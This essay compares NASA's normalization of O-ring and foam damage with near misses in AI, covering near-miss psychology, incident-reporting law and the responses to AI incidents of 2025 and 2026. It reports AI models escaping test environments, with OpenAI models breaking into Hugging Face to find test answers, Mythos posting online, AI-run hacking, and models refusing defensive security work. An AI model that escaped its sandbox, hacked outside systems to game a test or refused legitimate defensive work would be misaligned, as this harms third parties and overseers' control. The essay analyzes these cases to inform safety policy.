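Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from leaking out. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned away part of an O-ring. Engineers studied the damage and tried various fixes, including a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

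In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly found signs of danger, and each time NASA formally acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. At each review, NASA compared the latest damage with what it had accepted at the previous one, so the standard could slip without anyone deciding to lower it. For example, if NASA accepted damage 20% worse at each review, the limit after ten reviews would be about six times the original.

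The damage also followed a confusing pattern. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with O-ring damage might come before one with less damage or none, which convinced engineers that they had understood and fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage exceeded what they had accepted, but in circumstances so unusual that they didn't expect it to happen again. Eventually O-ring damage became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted.

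The presidential commission on the Challenger accident thought NASA had taken growing risks "because they got away with it the last time". Vaughan disagreed. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she wrote that no one was playing "Russian roulette", because engineering analysis and later successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. NASA did stop flights for obviously dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine.

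*Challenger*'s last flight came after 24 shuttle launches without a disaster. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if one launch in 25 were fatal, there would be a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

### The same mistake with foam

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had damaged heat-resistant tiles on the first shuttle flight, but NASA had always expected to replace some tiles after each flight, so it treated foam as a maintenance problem. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a similar piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

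Vaughan thinks the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents had nearly identical organizational causes. One difference is that engineers wrote worried memos about the O-rings before *Challenger*, whereas nobody seems to have done so about the foam before *Columbia*. The habit of accepting damage was even older in *Columbia*'s case, which apparently made people less likely to question it.

NASA made many changes after *Challenger*. It reviewed its list of critical problems, kept better records of faults and gave astronauts a role in approving launches. But its new safety office never got the direct authority that the commission had recommended, and safety staff at NASA's centers still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. Budget cuts later led NASA to reduce its safety staff, and a growing record of safe flights made the cuts look reasonable. The disaster interrupted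 the normalization of risk, but years of success started it again. Vaughan points out, though, that the changes may have prevented other accidents without anyone noticing.

The official *Columbia* investigators agreed with Vaughan's theory, but their agreement is not independent support because she worked for them and wrote the chapter of their report that compared the two accidents.

The shuttle accidents are also famous because they ended badly, so they can mislead in the same way as other well-known disasters. Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, who studies near misses, thinks they come before many man-made disasters, perhaps most, but NASA must also have accepted many faults that never destroyed anything. To find out whether a harmless outcome itself makes people less careful, researchers have to compare people who know about one with people who don't.

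### Experiments with lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a project that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's. An organization that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to avoid risks that happen to turn out well.

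In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked two groups to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Both groups saw the same data about failures, but only one also read about a near miss. That group tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that how dangerous something feels depends on associations, such as with an earlier good outcome, while people work out probabilities by following rules.

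The next experiments, by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, were about hurricanes. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes how about 100 people, some business students and others with an interest in risk, imagined buying a house in a hurricane-prone area. One group knew of no near misses, another knew of one the year before, and a third knew of near misses in each of the last three seasons. Everyone then decided whether to buy flood insurance.

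People who knew about a near miss bought less insurance, and some bought none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. In a second experiment, they were also less willing to evacuate. The effect appeared among specialists in risk and natural disasters as well as the general public, so general knowledge about risk doesn't seem to prevent it.

### "It held" or "it almost failed"

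Near misses do not always make people careless. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes a "resilient" near miss, which people take as a sign that they are well protected, from a "vulnerable" one, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose a tree stops a mudslide just before it reaches a house. The owner might conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that only the tree saved it.

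In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) tested this distinction with another imaginary hurricane. People who read about a near miss with no bad consequences took fewer precautions than people who read about no near miss. That difference disappeared when the description drew attention to harm. The harmless version made people more optimistic in general, which helped explain why they took fewer precautions, but it did not change how willing they were to take risks.

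If an AI agent escapes its test environment and an engineer notices an hour later, the AI company can truthfully report either that its monitoring worked or that the agent was loose for an hour. These experiments suggest that the first description would leave readers less cautious, even if both reports contained the same facts.

The evidence from real hurricanes is weaker. de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 people in Florida as the hurricane approached in 2019. It never made landfall there, and 255 of them answered a second survey several months later. Their average worry about floods had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but their estimates of how likely a flood was and how much damage it would do had not changed significantly. People naturally worry less once a storm has gone, so even this small fall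 may have had nothing to do with the near miss. To find out, the survey would also have needed to measure their worry before the hurricane threatened.

Dillon also cites a 1998 study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm had only a minor influence on whether they evacuated. Experiments support the near-miss effect fairly well, but it may be small when people face a real storm.

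### What a rational person would learn

It can be reasonable to become calmer after a near miss. A failure that people survive should raise their estimate of how often failures occur, but lower their estimate of how bad a failure is likely to be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system breaks out of its test network in either 1 percent or 10 percent of years, and that a breakout has either a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the two values in each pair seem equally likely, the expected chance of a breakout is 5.5 percent a year, and the expected chance that it is catastrophic is 30 percent. Multiplying them gives a 1.65 percent chance of catastrophe in the coming year.

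Now a breakout happens and does no harm. A breakout is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so the probability of that rate rises from 50 to 91 percent, and the expected chance of another breakout rises to 9.2 percent a year. A harmless outcome is also more likely if breakouts are mild (90 percent, against 50 percent otherwise), so the expected chance that the next one is catastrophic falls from 30 to 24.3 percent. The table shows the effect of another harmless breakout in each of the next two years.

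| Harmless breakouts so far | Chance of a breakout next year | Chance that a breakout is catastrophic | Chance of catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 30.0% | 1.65% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 24.3% | 2.23% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 19.4% | 1.93% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 15.9% | 1.58% |

The first harmless breakout should make people more worried, because they mainly learn from it that breakouts are common. By the third, they already know this, so the main news is that they have survived again. They should then be slightly less worried than they were at the start.

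From the outside, this looks much like NASA's growing confidence in its O-rings. The calculation justifies that confidence only if each breakout tests the same danger. If a much more capable AI system replaces the old one, the danger could jump just when the people in charge are calmest. If the chance that a breakout is catastrophic goes back to 30 percent while breakouts remain common, the risk is 3.0 percent, almost double the figure in the last row.

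The reason for survival also matters. If the first breakout did no harm only because the network happened to be offline for repairs, the outcome is not evidence of how dangerous breakouts usually are. The expected chance that a breakout is catastrophic should therefore stay at 30 percent, and the yearly risk should rise to 2.8 percent instead of 2.2.

People in the hurricane experiments seem to go wrong here. They know luck saved them but feel safer anyway. Dillon believes that near misses affect behavior by changing how bad people think a disaster would be, not how likely they think it is. In the example, that would mean lowering the severity estimate after a lucky escape and leaving the frequency estimate unchanged, both of which are mistakes.

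### How aviation learns from near misses

In 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, and removes names before sharing what it learns. If someone reports an unintentional rule violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their license, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

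The system works because it gives people a reason to report events they could easily have kept quiet about. A pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude gets some protection from punishment, and the report goes to an organization that cannot punish anyone. Other crews then learn about the danger. Specialists can investigate near misses that crews might otherwise have treated as successes, and look for patterns that no single crew would see.

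Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it. The number of lives the system has saved is also hard to calculate, since aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved since 1976. But the TWA crash shows how valuable one shared report could have been.

### Do AI companies have to report near misses?

A 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists proposed the aviation system as a model for AI. Three years later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses.

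Some public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, include events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. However, that database depends on news stories and reports from the public, so it will usually miss an incident that a company noticed and stopped internally.

The laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, and the definition does not include near misses. Companies have 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm.

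California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, comes a little closer. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer loses control of a model, or someone steals the files needed to run it, the event counts only if it kills or injures someone. But if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the incident can count even if it does no harm, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe is materially higher.

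New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its law tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

These three laws leave a large gap. A developer would probably not have to report under any of them that its AI system had copied itself to an outside server, if the system hadn't deceived or hurt anyone. Pilots have more reason to report a near miss, such as flying too low before landing safely.

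Requiring companies to report every near miss could give regulators more reports than they could read. Companies would also have to decide what counts as a near miss when AI systems make harmless mistakes all day. Sidhu and colleagues list this boundary as an open question. Automated monitoring can help, but it misses a lot. In a study they cite of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Near misses are probably even easier to overlook, since there may be no affected customer to report them.

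An AI version of the aviation reporting system could start with voluntary, confidential reports from employees. It would need to protect those employees from their employers as well as from regulators, because a report might reveal a commercial secret or delay a profitable release.

### When people become more careful

Visible harm makes caution more likely. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*, a study of people on the American Gulf Coast, found that each additional bad experience with a tropical cyclone, such as damage to a home, was associated with a 3.78 percent increase in perceived personal risk.

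A close call can be enough to make people see a danger, though. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, found that the 106 students who had had a close call in the past year tended to see farm work as more dangerous. The share of them with high risk perception ranged from 78 percent for livestock to 91 percent for general risks to themselves. Among the 58 who had suffered a severe injury, it was 98 percent for every type of risk. Some of these students may work on more dangerous farms, which would explain both their close calls and their concern. Still, someone who narrowly avoids being gored by a bull can probably recognize the danger without an expert's help.

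People can become less careful when incidents are close together or far apart. Small failures in quick succession come to seem routine, as O-ring damage did. After a serious accident, a long quiet period gives people time to cut budgets and forget why they introduced a rule. *Columbia* was lost 17 years after *Challenger*. For AI, the worst combination might be a steady stream of harmless incidents while the systems become more powerful.

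People also need to know what caused an accident or near miss, or they can't tell whether they have fixed the problem or just been lucky since. NASA's engineers mistook luck for a fix with the O-rings, and an AI company could do the same after retraining a model until its bad behavior became rare.

Pilots have an obvious reason to care about near misses, because they are on the plane. An AI company's managers may gain from an early release while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. But the experiments suggest that bearing the loss isn't enough to make people careful, because the people who bought too little flood insurance were imagining damage to their own homes.

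This makes independent investigation especially important. After *Columbia*, the investigators recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs, so it could question a risk that everyone else had accepted. Investigators of AI incidents would need similar independence and access to detailed records of what the system did. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current AI agents may not keep records good enough to trace what went wrong.

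## What followed the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

By December 2026, AI had not caused a disaster comparable to thalidomide or Chernobyl, but it had broken into many computer systems, sometimes on a hacker's instructions and sometimes without being told to. The responses to these break-ins are the best evidence so far of how people react to a warning about AI, but a break-in that exposes some data can't show how governments would react to thousands of deaths.

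It is also hard to tell which responses the incidents caused. Companies and governments were already changing their AI policies in 2026, so a change that followed an incident might have happened anyway. The best evidence of a link is that the people responding cited the incident as a reason, but some of them may have wanted the same change for years and used the incident to argue for it.

### Break-ins that changed little

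In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages but was nearly forgotten by the new year, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 post on the newsletter Digital Spirits. The biggest response in Washington was a hearing that also covered quantum computing and cloud services, apparently the one recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*.

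The next case did far more damage and got less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. AI did about three quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence, and took control of the state of Jalisco's computing infrastructure. In a breach at a Mexican water utility, Claude identified the systems that control the physical equipment as a valuable target, although the attackers had not set out to reach them. The post's evidence about the response is mostly American, so Mexican officials may have done more than it suggests.

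Few people outside the field noticed two other warning signs in 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of an isolated test environment and, without being told to, posted on public web pages. On July 1, the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that AI seems to have run from start to finish.

The capabilities of Mythos did change American policy. According to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration took a hands-off approach to AI until the model's hacking abilities alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June, the president signed an order that invited companies to give the government 30 days to test new models before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

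Later that week, the government went much further and imposed temporary export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable, because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, including its own staff, for two weeks. Nobody had been hurt, yet this response was tougher than anything the federal government did in the two months after the Hugging Face incident. Governments may sometimes respond more strongly to a demonstration of what a model can do than to an accident.

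### Was Hugging Face a warning shot?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible.

The incident did far too little harm to count as a partial catastrophe. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that it should make people take loss of control seriously, because no human was involved, nobody intended it and it did real harm. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at Britain's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". OpenAI, the company responsible, did the same five weeks later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*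 (2026).

Others saw OpenAI's statement as advertising. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Kahn and Forlini also noticed that a company that admits its model hacked another firm is both confessing and boasting about the model.

The event is still informative, though the statement may well have had a promotional tone. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI did, and outside researchers later examined some of the evidence. The incident also brought OpenAI a subpoena and damaging delays, which it would be unlikely to accept for the sake of publicity. Jake Williams of IANS Research made a better criticism, suspecting that OpenAI's own controls had failed. OpenAI's August report largely confirmed his suspicion: one of its teams had noticed unauthorized internet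 access in late May, and the company's main monitoring system was not running on the tests.

The incident counts as a warning shot as defined here, meaning visible evidence of danger. According to Fortune (2026), Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, concluded that the models were trying to get a better score and had no longer-term scheme. The incident is therefore good evidence that capable agents can do harm nobody ordered, but weaker evidence that they seek power for its own sake.

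The table lists the main responses that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Link to the incident |
|---|---|---|
| By early August | Anthropic discloses three similar cases | Direct, as the incident prompted its search |
| August 3 | A House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general publish letters to OpenAI | Direct |
| August 6 | Meta discloses a similar case | Unclear |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a training pause and tighter controls | Direct, but a new model's abilities were a second reason |
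| September 12 | Dario Amodei calls for slower development | Direct, as one of two reasons |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Indirect, through journalists and critics |
| November 3 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Came later |
| By December 4 | Three major AI bills are before Congress or in draft | Came later |

### What the AI companies changed

The first effect was that a rival company checked for the same problem. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organizations. These were less serious. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the models had not escaped, because someone had given them internet access by accident. The United Airlines warning in 1974 had failed to prompt a similar check by a rival.

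OpenAI's own response was larger. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the incident and to early signs that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, so it is impossible to say how much the incident alone caused. But some of the response clearly came from the incident. Immediately afterwards, and before reaching its conclusion about Astra on August 7, OpenAI stopped its research systems from running many tasks in which models could execute code or reach the internet.

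The pause got the headlines, but the permanent changes probably matter more. Take the earlier example of a 2 percent yearly extinction hazard over thirty years. A two-week pause that removed all danger while it lasted would lower the total risk by about 0.04 percentage points. Controls that permanently cut the hazard by just one hundredth would lower it by 0.33 points, about eight times as much. (A pause is also useful if it gives engineers time to build such controls, as this one did.)

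OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the calculation after improving its monitors with the incident in mind, and the next failure may look different.

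The outside investigation was weaker than the one that followed *Columbia*. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI gave three researchers from METR and Redwood Research six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. There was so much material that they had to analyze it with an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13 and had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them in, since it didn't have to. But a company that chooses its investigators and decides what they see can also keep them away from the worst evidence.

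Anthropic did not pause, and said on August 14 that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios summarized both companies' position as "neither is stopping". The episode doesn't settle which race model is right. A two-week pause by one company is too short to show whether rivals would exploit a longer one, and Anthropic may have believed that its own incidents called for a less drastic response.

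### Letters, a subpoena and an essay

Officials reacted within two weeks. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee sent a letter asking for a briefing on how the models had got past OpenAI's safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The same subcommittee had also helped hold the hearing on quantum computing, AI and the cloud. A hearing is, if anything, a bigger formal step than a letter, so the main difference in July was how many other people also responded.

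The state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of test that had led to the hacking until it could run such tests safely. They also said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

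In Congress, Representative Greg Casar led 28 members in demanding more information from OpenAI, and 21 in a similar letter to Anthropic. On September 2, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said that neither company had been open enough and that OpenAI had failed to release its logs. The incident strengthened a call for AI regulation that Casar was already making.

All of these letters are about the incidents, so the link between them is certain. The letters' effect is much less certain, because they mostly asked for information and could not change any rule. The existing rules had a relevant gap, because most AI regulation doesn't apply to models that companies use only internally, as Wallich pointed out. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed.

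People inside the companies also began to talk about slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. With so many signatures, the statement may have been in preparation before OpenAI's announcement, which came only a week earlier. Sam Altman's comments are more clearly connected to the incident. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and said that society might need more time to adapt to AI's new abilities.

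Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on September 12. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls the essay a real reversal and attributes it to the Hugging Face incident and to AI systems having started to help build their successors. Amodei had earlier said that much stronger action would need evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and this seems to be the kind of evidence he meant.

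The incident was probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic had already talked publicly about a pause in June, and one of its employees had resigned over safety a few days before the essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic took one concrete step alongside the essay, giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026).

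### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement at the White House. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The agreement also includes protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

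The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. According to its text, laws might make sense later. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures.

Accounts differ on whether the incident led to the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The Associated Press says the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and also reports widespread local opposition to data centers. Both accounts could be right. The promise about unintended access looks like a reaction to the summer's break-ins, but an administration facing midterm elections had other reasons to be seen acting.

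Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged because it does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only regulation, legal liability and a change in the race would reduce the danger.

### More AI, and fewer safety researchers

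Some people drew the opposite lesson from the incident and asked for more AI. Hugging Face had needed AI to investigate the attack, but American models kept refusing because the work looked too much like hacking, so the company used a Chinese open model that it could run on its own computers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions.

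Other companies agreed, or saw an opportunity. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many of them signed an open letter on July 24 urging the government not to ban open models. Three days later, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open AI tools for defense. Robert Trager of Oxford instead expected governments to restrict open models, because attackers could use them too. Delangue's complaint was reasonable, and better defenses would limit the damage from ordinary attacks, but they would do little to reduce the danger from a future system that no defender could match.

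Releases also continued. OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products on the day of the accord. In November, it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, from the model line whose hacking abilities had helped to cause the summer's pause, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. These releases show that the slowdown was brief, but they don't prove that the companies ignored the warnings, because they may have fixed the problems first.

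The New York Times reported on September 29 that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of tests months before the incident. According to the employees' account in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. This resembles NASA's treatment of the space shuttle's O-rings, except that OpenAI's executives seem to have openly cited the schedule as a reason.

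On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.

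METR had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, but the dispute may not have been about it. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders, and it is hard to say who is right without seeing the messages. Whoever is right, the dismissals could have a bad effect on other employees. The three wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If staff become afraid to talk to an outside evaluator, people who could learn from the next near miss are less likely to hear about it.

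### Elections and bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, lists the campaign's AI issues as job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. So there is little reason to credit the result to the Hugging Face incident. Transformer nevertheless thought the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

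By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
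- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

The last of these comes closest to the July incident, in which an unreleased model harmed another company. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it. The drafters may therefore have had Hugging Face in mind, but lawyers and researchers had proposed liability and outside evaluation long before. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's main scenario.

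If one of these bills passes, the incident will probably get more credit than Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests it deserves. The break-ins made the problem urgent, and specialists had policies ready, but a bill may pass only because an election fought mostly over other issues changed control of Congress.

### Why did people notice this one?

Hugging Face's CEO, Delangue, called the incident "the first autonomous agent cyber attack" in a post quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, but Sysdig had described JadePuffer more than three weeks earlier. If the head of an AI company had missed JadePuffer, or didn't think it counted, most politicians had surely never heard of it.

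The table compares the five incidents.

| Incident | Did a person direct the AI? | Outside victims? | Who made it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hacking campaign | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, in a dedicated report |
| Mexican breaches | Yes | Yes, on a huge scale | Security companies |
| Mythos escape | No | None known | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document |
| JadePuffer | Apparently not during the attack | Yes | A security company |
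| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The amount of harm clearly doesn't explain the difference, because the Mexican breaches did the most damage. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that presentation mattered, since a leading AI company publicly said that the July incident was important. Nobody with similar authority did this for JadePuffer or the Mexican breaches. Such an announcement may be necessary, but it is evidently not enough, because Anthropic made one about the Chinese campaign and attention still faded after front-page coverage.

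The post also says that the July incident made a better story, like science fiction coming true. The table gives this some support. In the Chinese and Mexican cases, people could blame a human hacker, and in the Mythos case there was no victim. The Hugging Face incident had a victim and no human attacker. Officials could also question an American company, which is easier than questioning a foreign spy or an unknown criminal. The skill of the attack may have added to the alarm, because OpenAI's models found and used previously unknown software flaws.

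Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge gave Kahn and Forlini a different explanation. He doubted that the incident alone would lead to regulation, but thought American regulators had now had several wake-up moments, including Mythos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official starts out 5 percent sure that AI is dangerous and that each of the five incidents doubles the odds. After four, the official is 46 percent sure, and after the fifth, 63 percent. If the official acts only when danger seems more likely than not, the fifth incident will seem to be the only cause, even though it was no more informative than the others.

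Five cases are too few to distinguish these explanations, especially since the one people noticed came last, but the next incident might make it possible. If warnings accumulate, another break-in of the same size should provoke at least as strong a response. If the response depended on novelty, a second break-in should provoke a weaker one, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Casar's letter to Anthropic drew fewer signatures, which fits the second prediction, but Anthropic's incidents were also less serious.

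## How should a survivable catastrophe be valued?

The Hugging Face break-in did little harm and led OpenAI to monitor its models more closely, so it is easy to call it a useful lesson. If an AI disaster killed thousands of people and also led to closer monitoring, it would be much harder to say whether the world was better or worse off.

The value of a partial catastrophe, W, has two parts:

W = −H + (S₁ − S₀) · V

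H is the direct harm, V is the value of humanity's survival, and S₀ and S₁ are humanity's chances of survival without and with the event. The difference between S₁ and S₀ must measure only how the event changes those chances, not what it reveals about how high they already were.

### How large a loss would break even?

In the earlier 30-year example, the extinction hazard is 0.02 a year, and a partial catastrophe today halves it. The chance of survival rises from 54.9 to 74.1 percent. Suppose the disaster also permanently destroys a fraction h of the value of surviving, counted at year 30. Only survivors are left to bear that loss, so H is h · S₁ · V, and the two parts cancel when

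h = 1 − S₀/S₁ = 1 − 0.549/0.741 = 25.9 percent

If we simply count people, that is more than two billion deaths.

The break-even loss is lower in a world where such disasters might happen at any time, at a rate of 0.05 a year. Compared with a world that never has them, it is 17.3 percent per disaster. The break-even loss is 18.1 percent for a disaster in year 10 and 9.5 percent for one in year 20. It falls because a later disaster leaves fewer years in which the lower hazard can save anyone, while the loss at year 30 is just as large.

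A disaster that raises the later hazard has no break-even point. At a hazard of 0.03, the chance of survival falls to 40.7 percent, so the disaster makes things worse even if it hurts nobody directly.

The break-even loss also depends on how large the risk was to begin with. The superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent. Halving that chance would be worth a loss of only about 0.12 percent of the population, or roughly 10 million people. Halving the hazard behind the experts' 17 percent estimate would be worth a loss of 8.9 percent.

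### What a two-outcome model gets wrong

In a model with only extinction and prosperity, the value of the future in this example is 54.9 percent of V. The table shows the value when partial catastrophes can also happen, for two sizes of permanent loss.

| Extinction hazard after a partial catastrophe | Value if it destroys 5% | Value if it destroys 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.2% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 52.7% | 42.1% |
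| 0.03 | 46.0% | 37.1% |

The two-outcome model is too pessimistic in the top left cell and too optimistic in the other five. This could change a decision about whether to build AI. In the two-outcome model, if a world without AI were perfectly safe, AI would have to make the future 1.82 times as good to justify the risk. With a 5 percent loss, that figure falls to 1.63 if people respond cautiously and rises to 2.17 if they respond recklessly.

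Some two-outcome models may take their extinction risk from forecasters who had warning shots in mind. Those estimates already allow for how people would respond to a survivable catastrophe, so the models leave out only its direct harm. That omission can only make them too optimistic.

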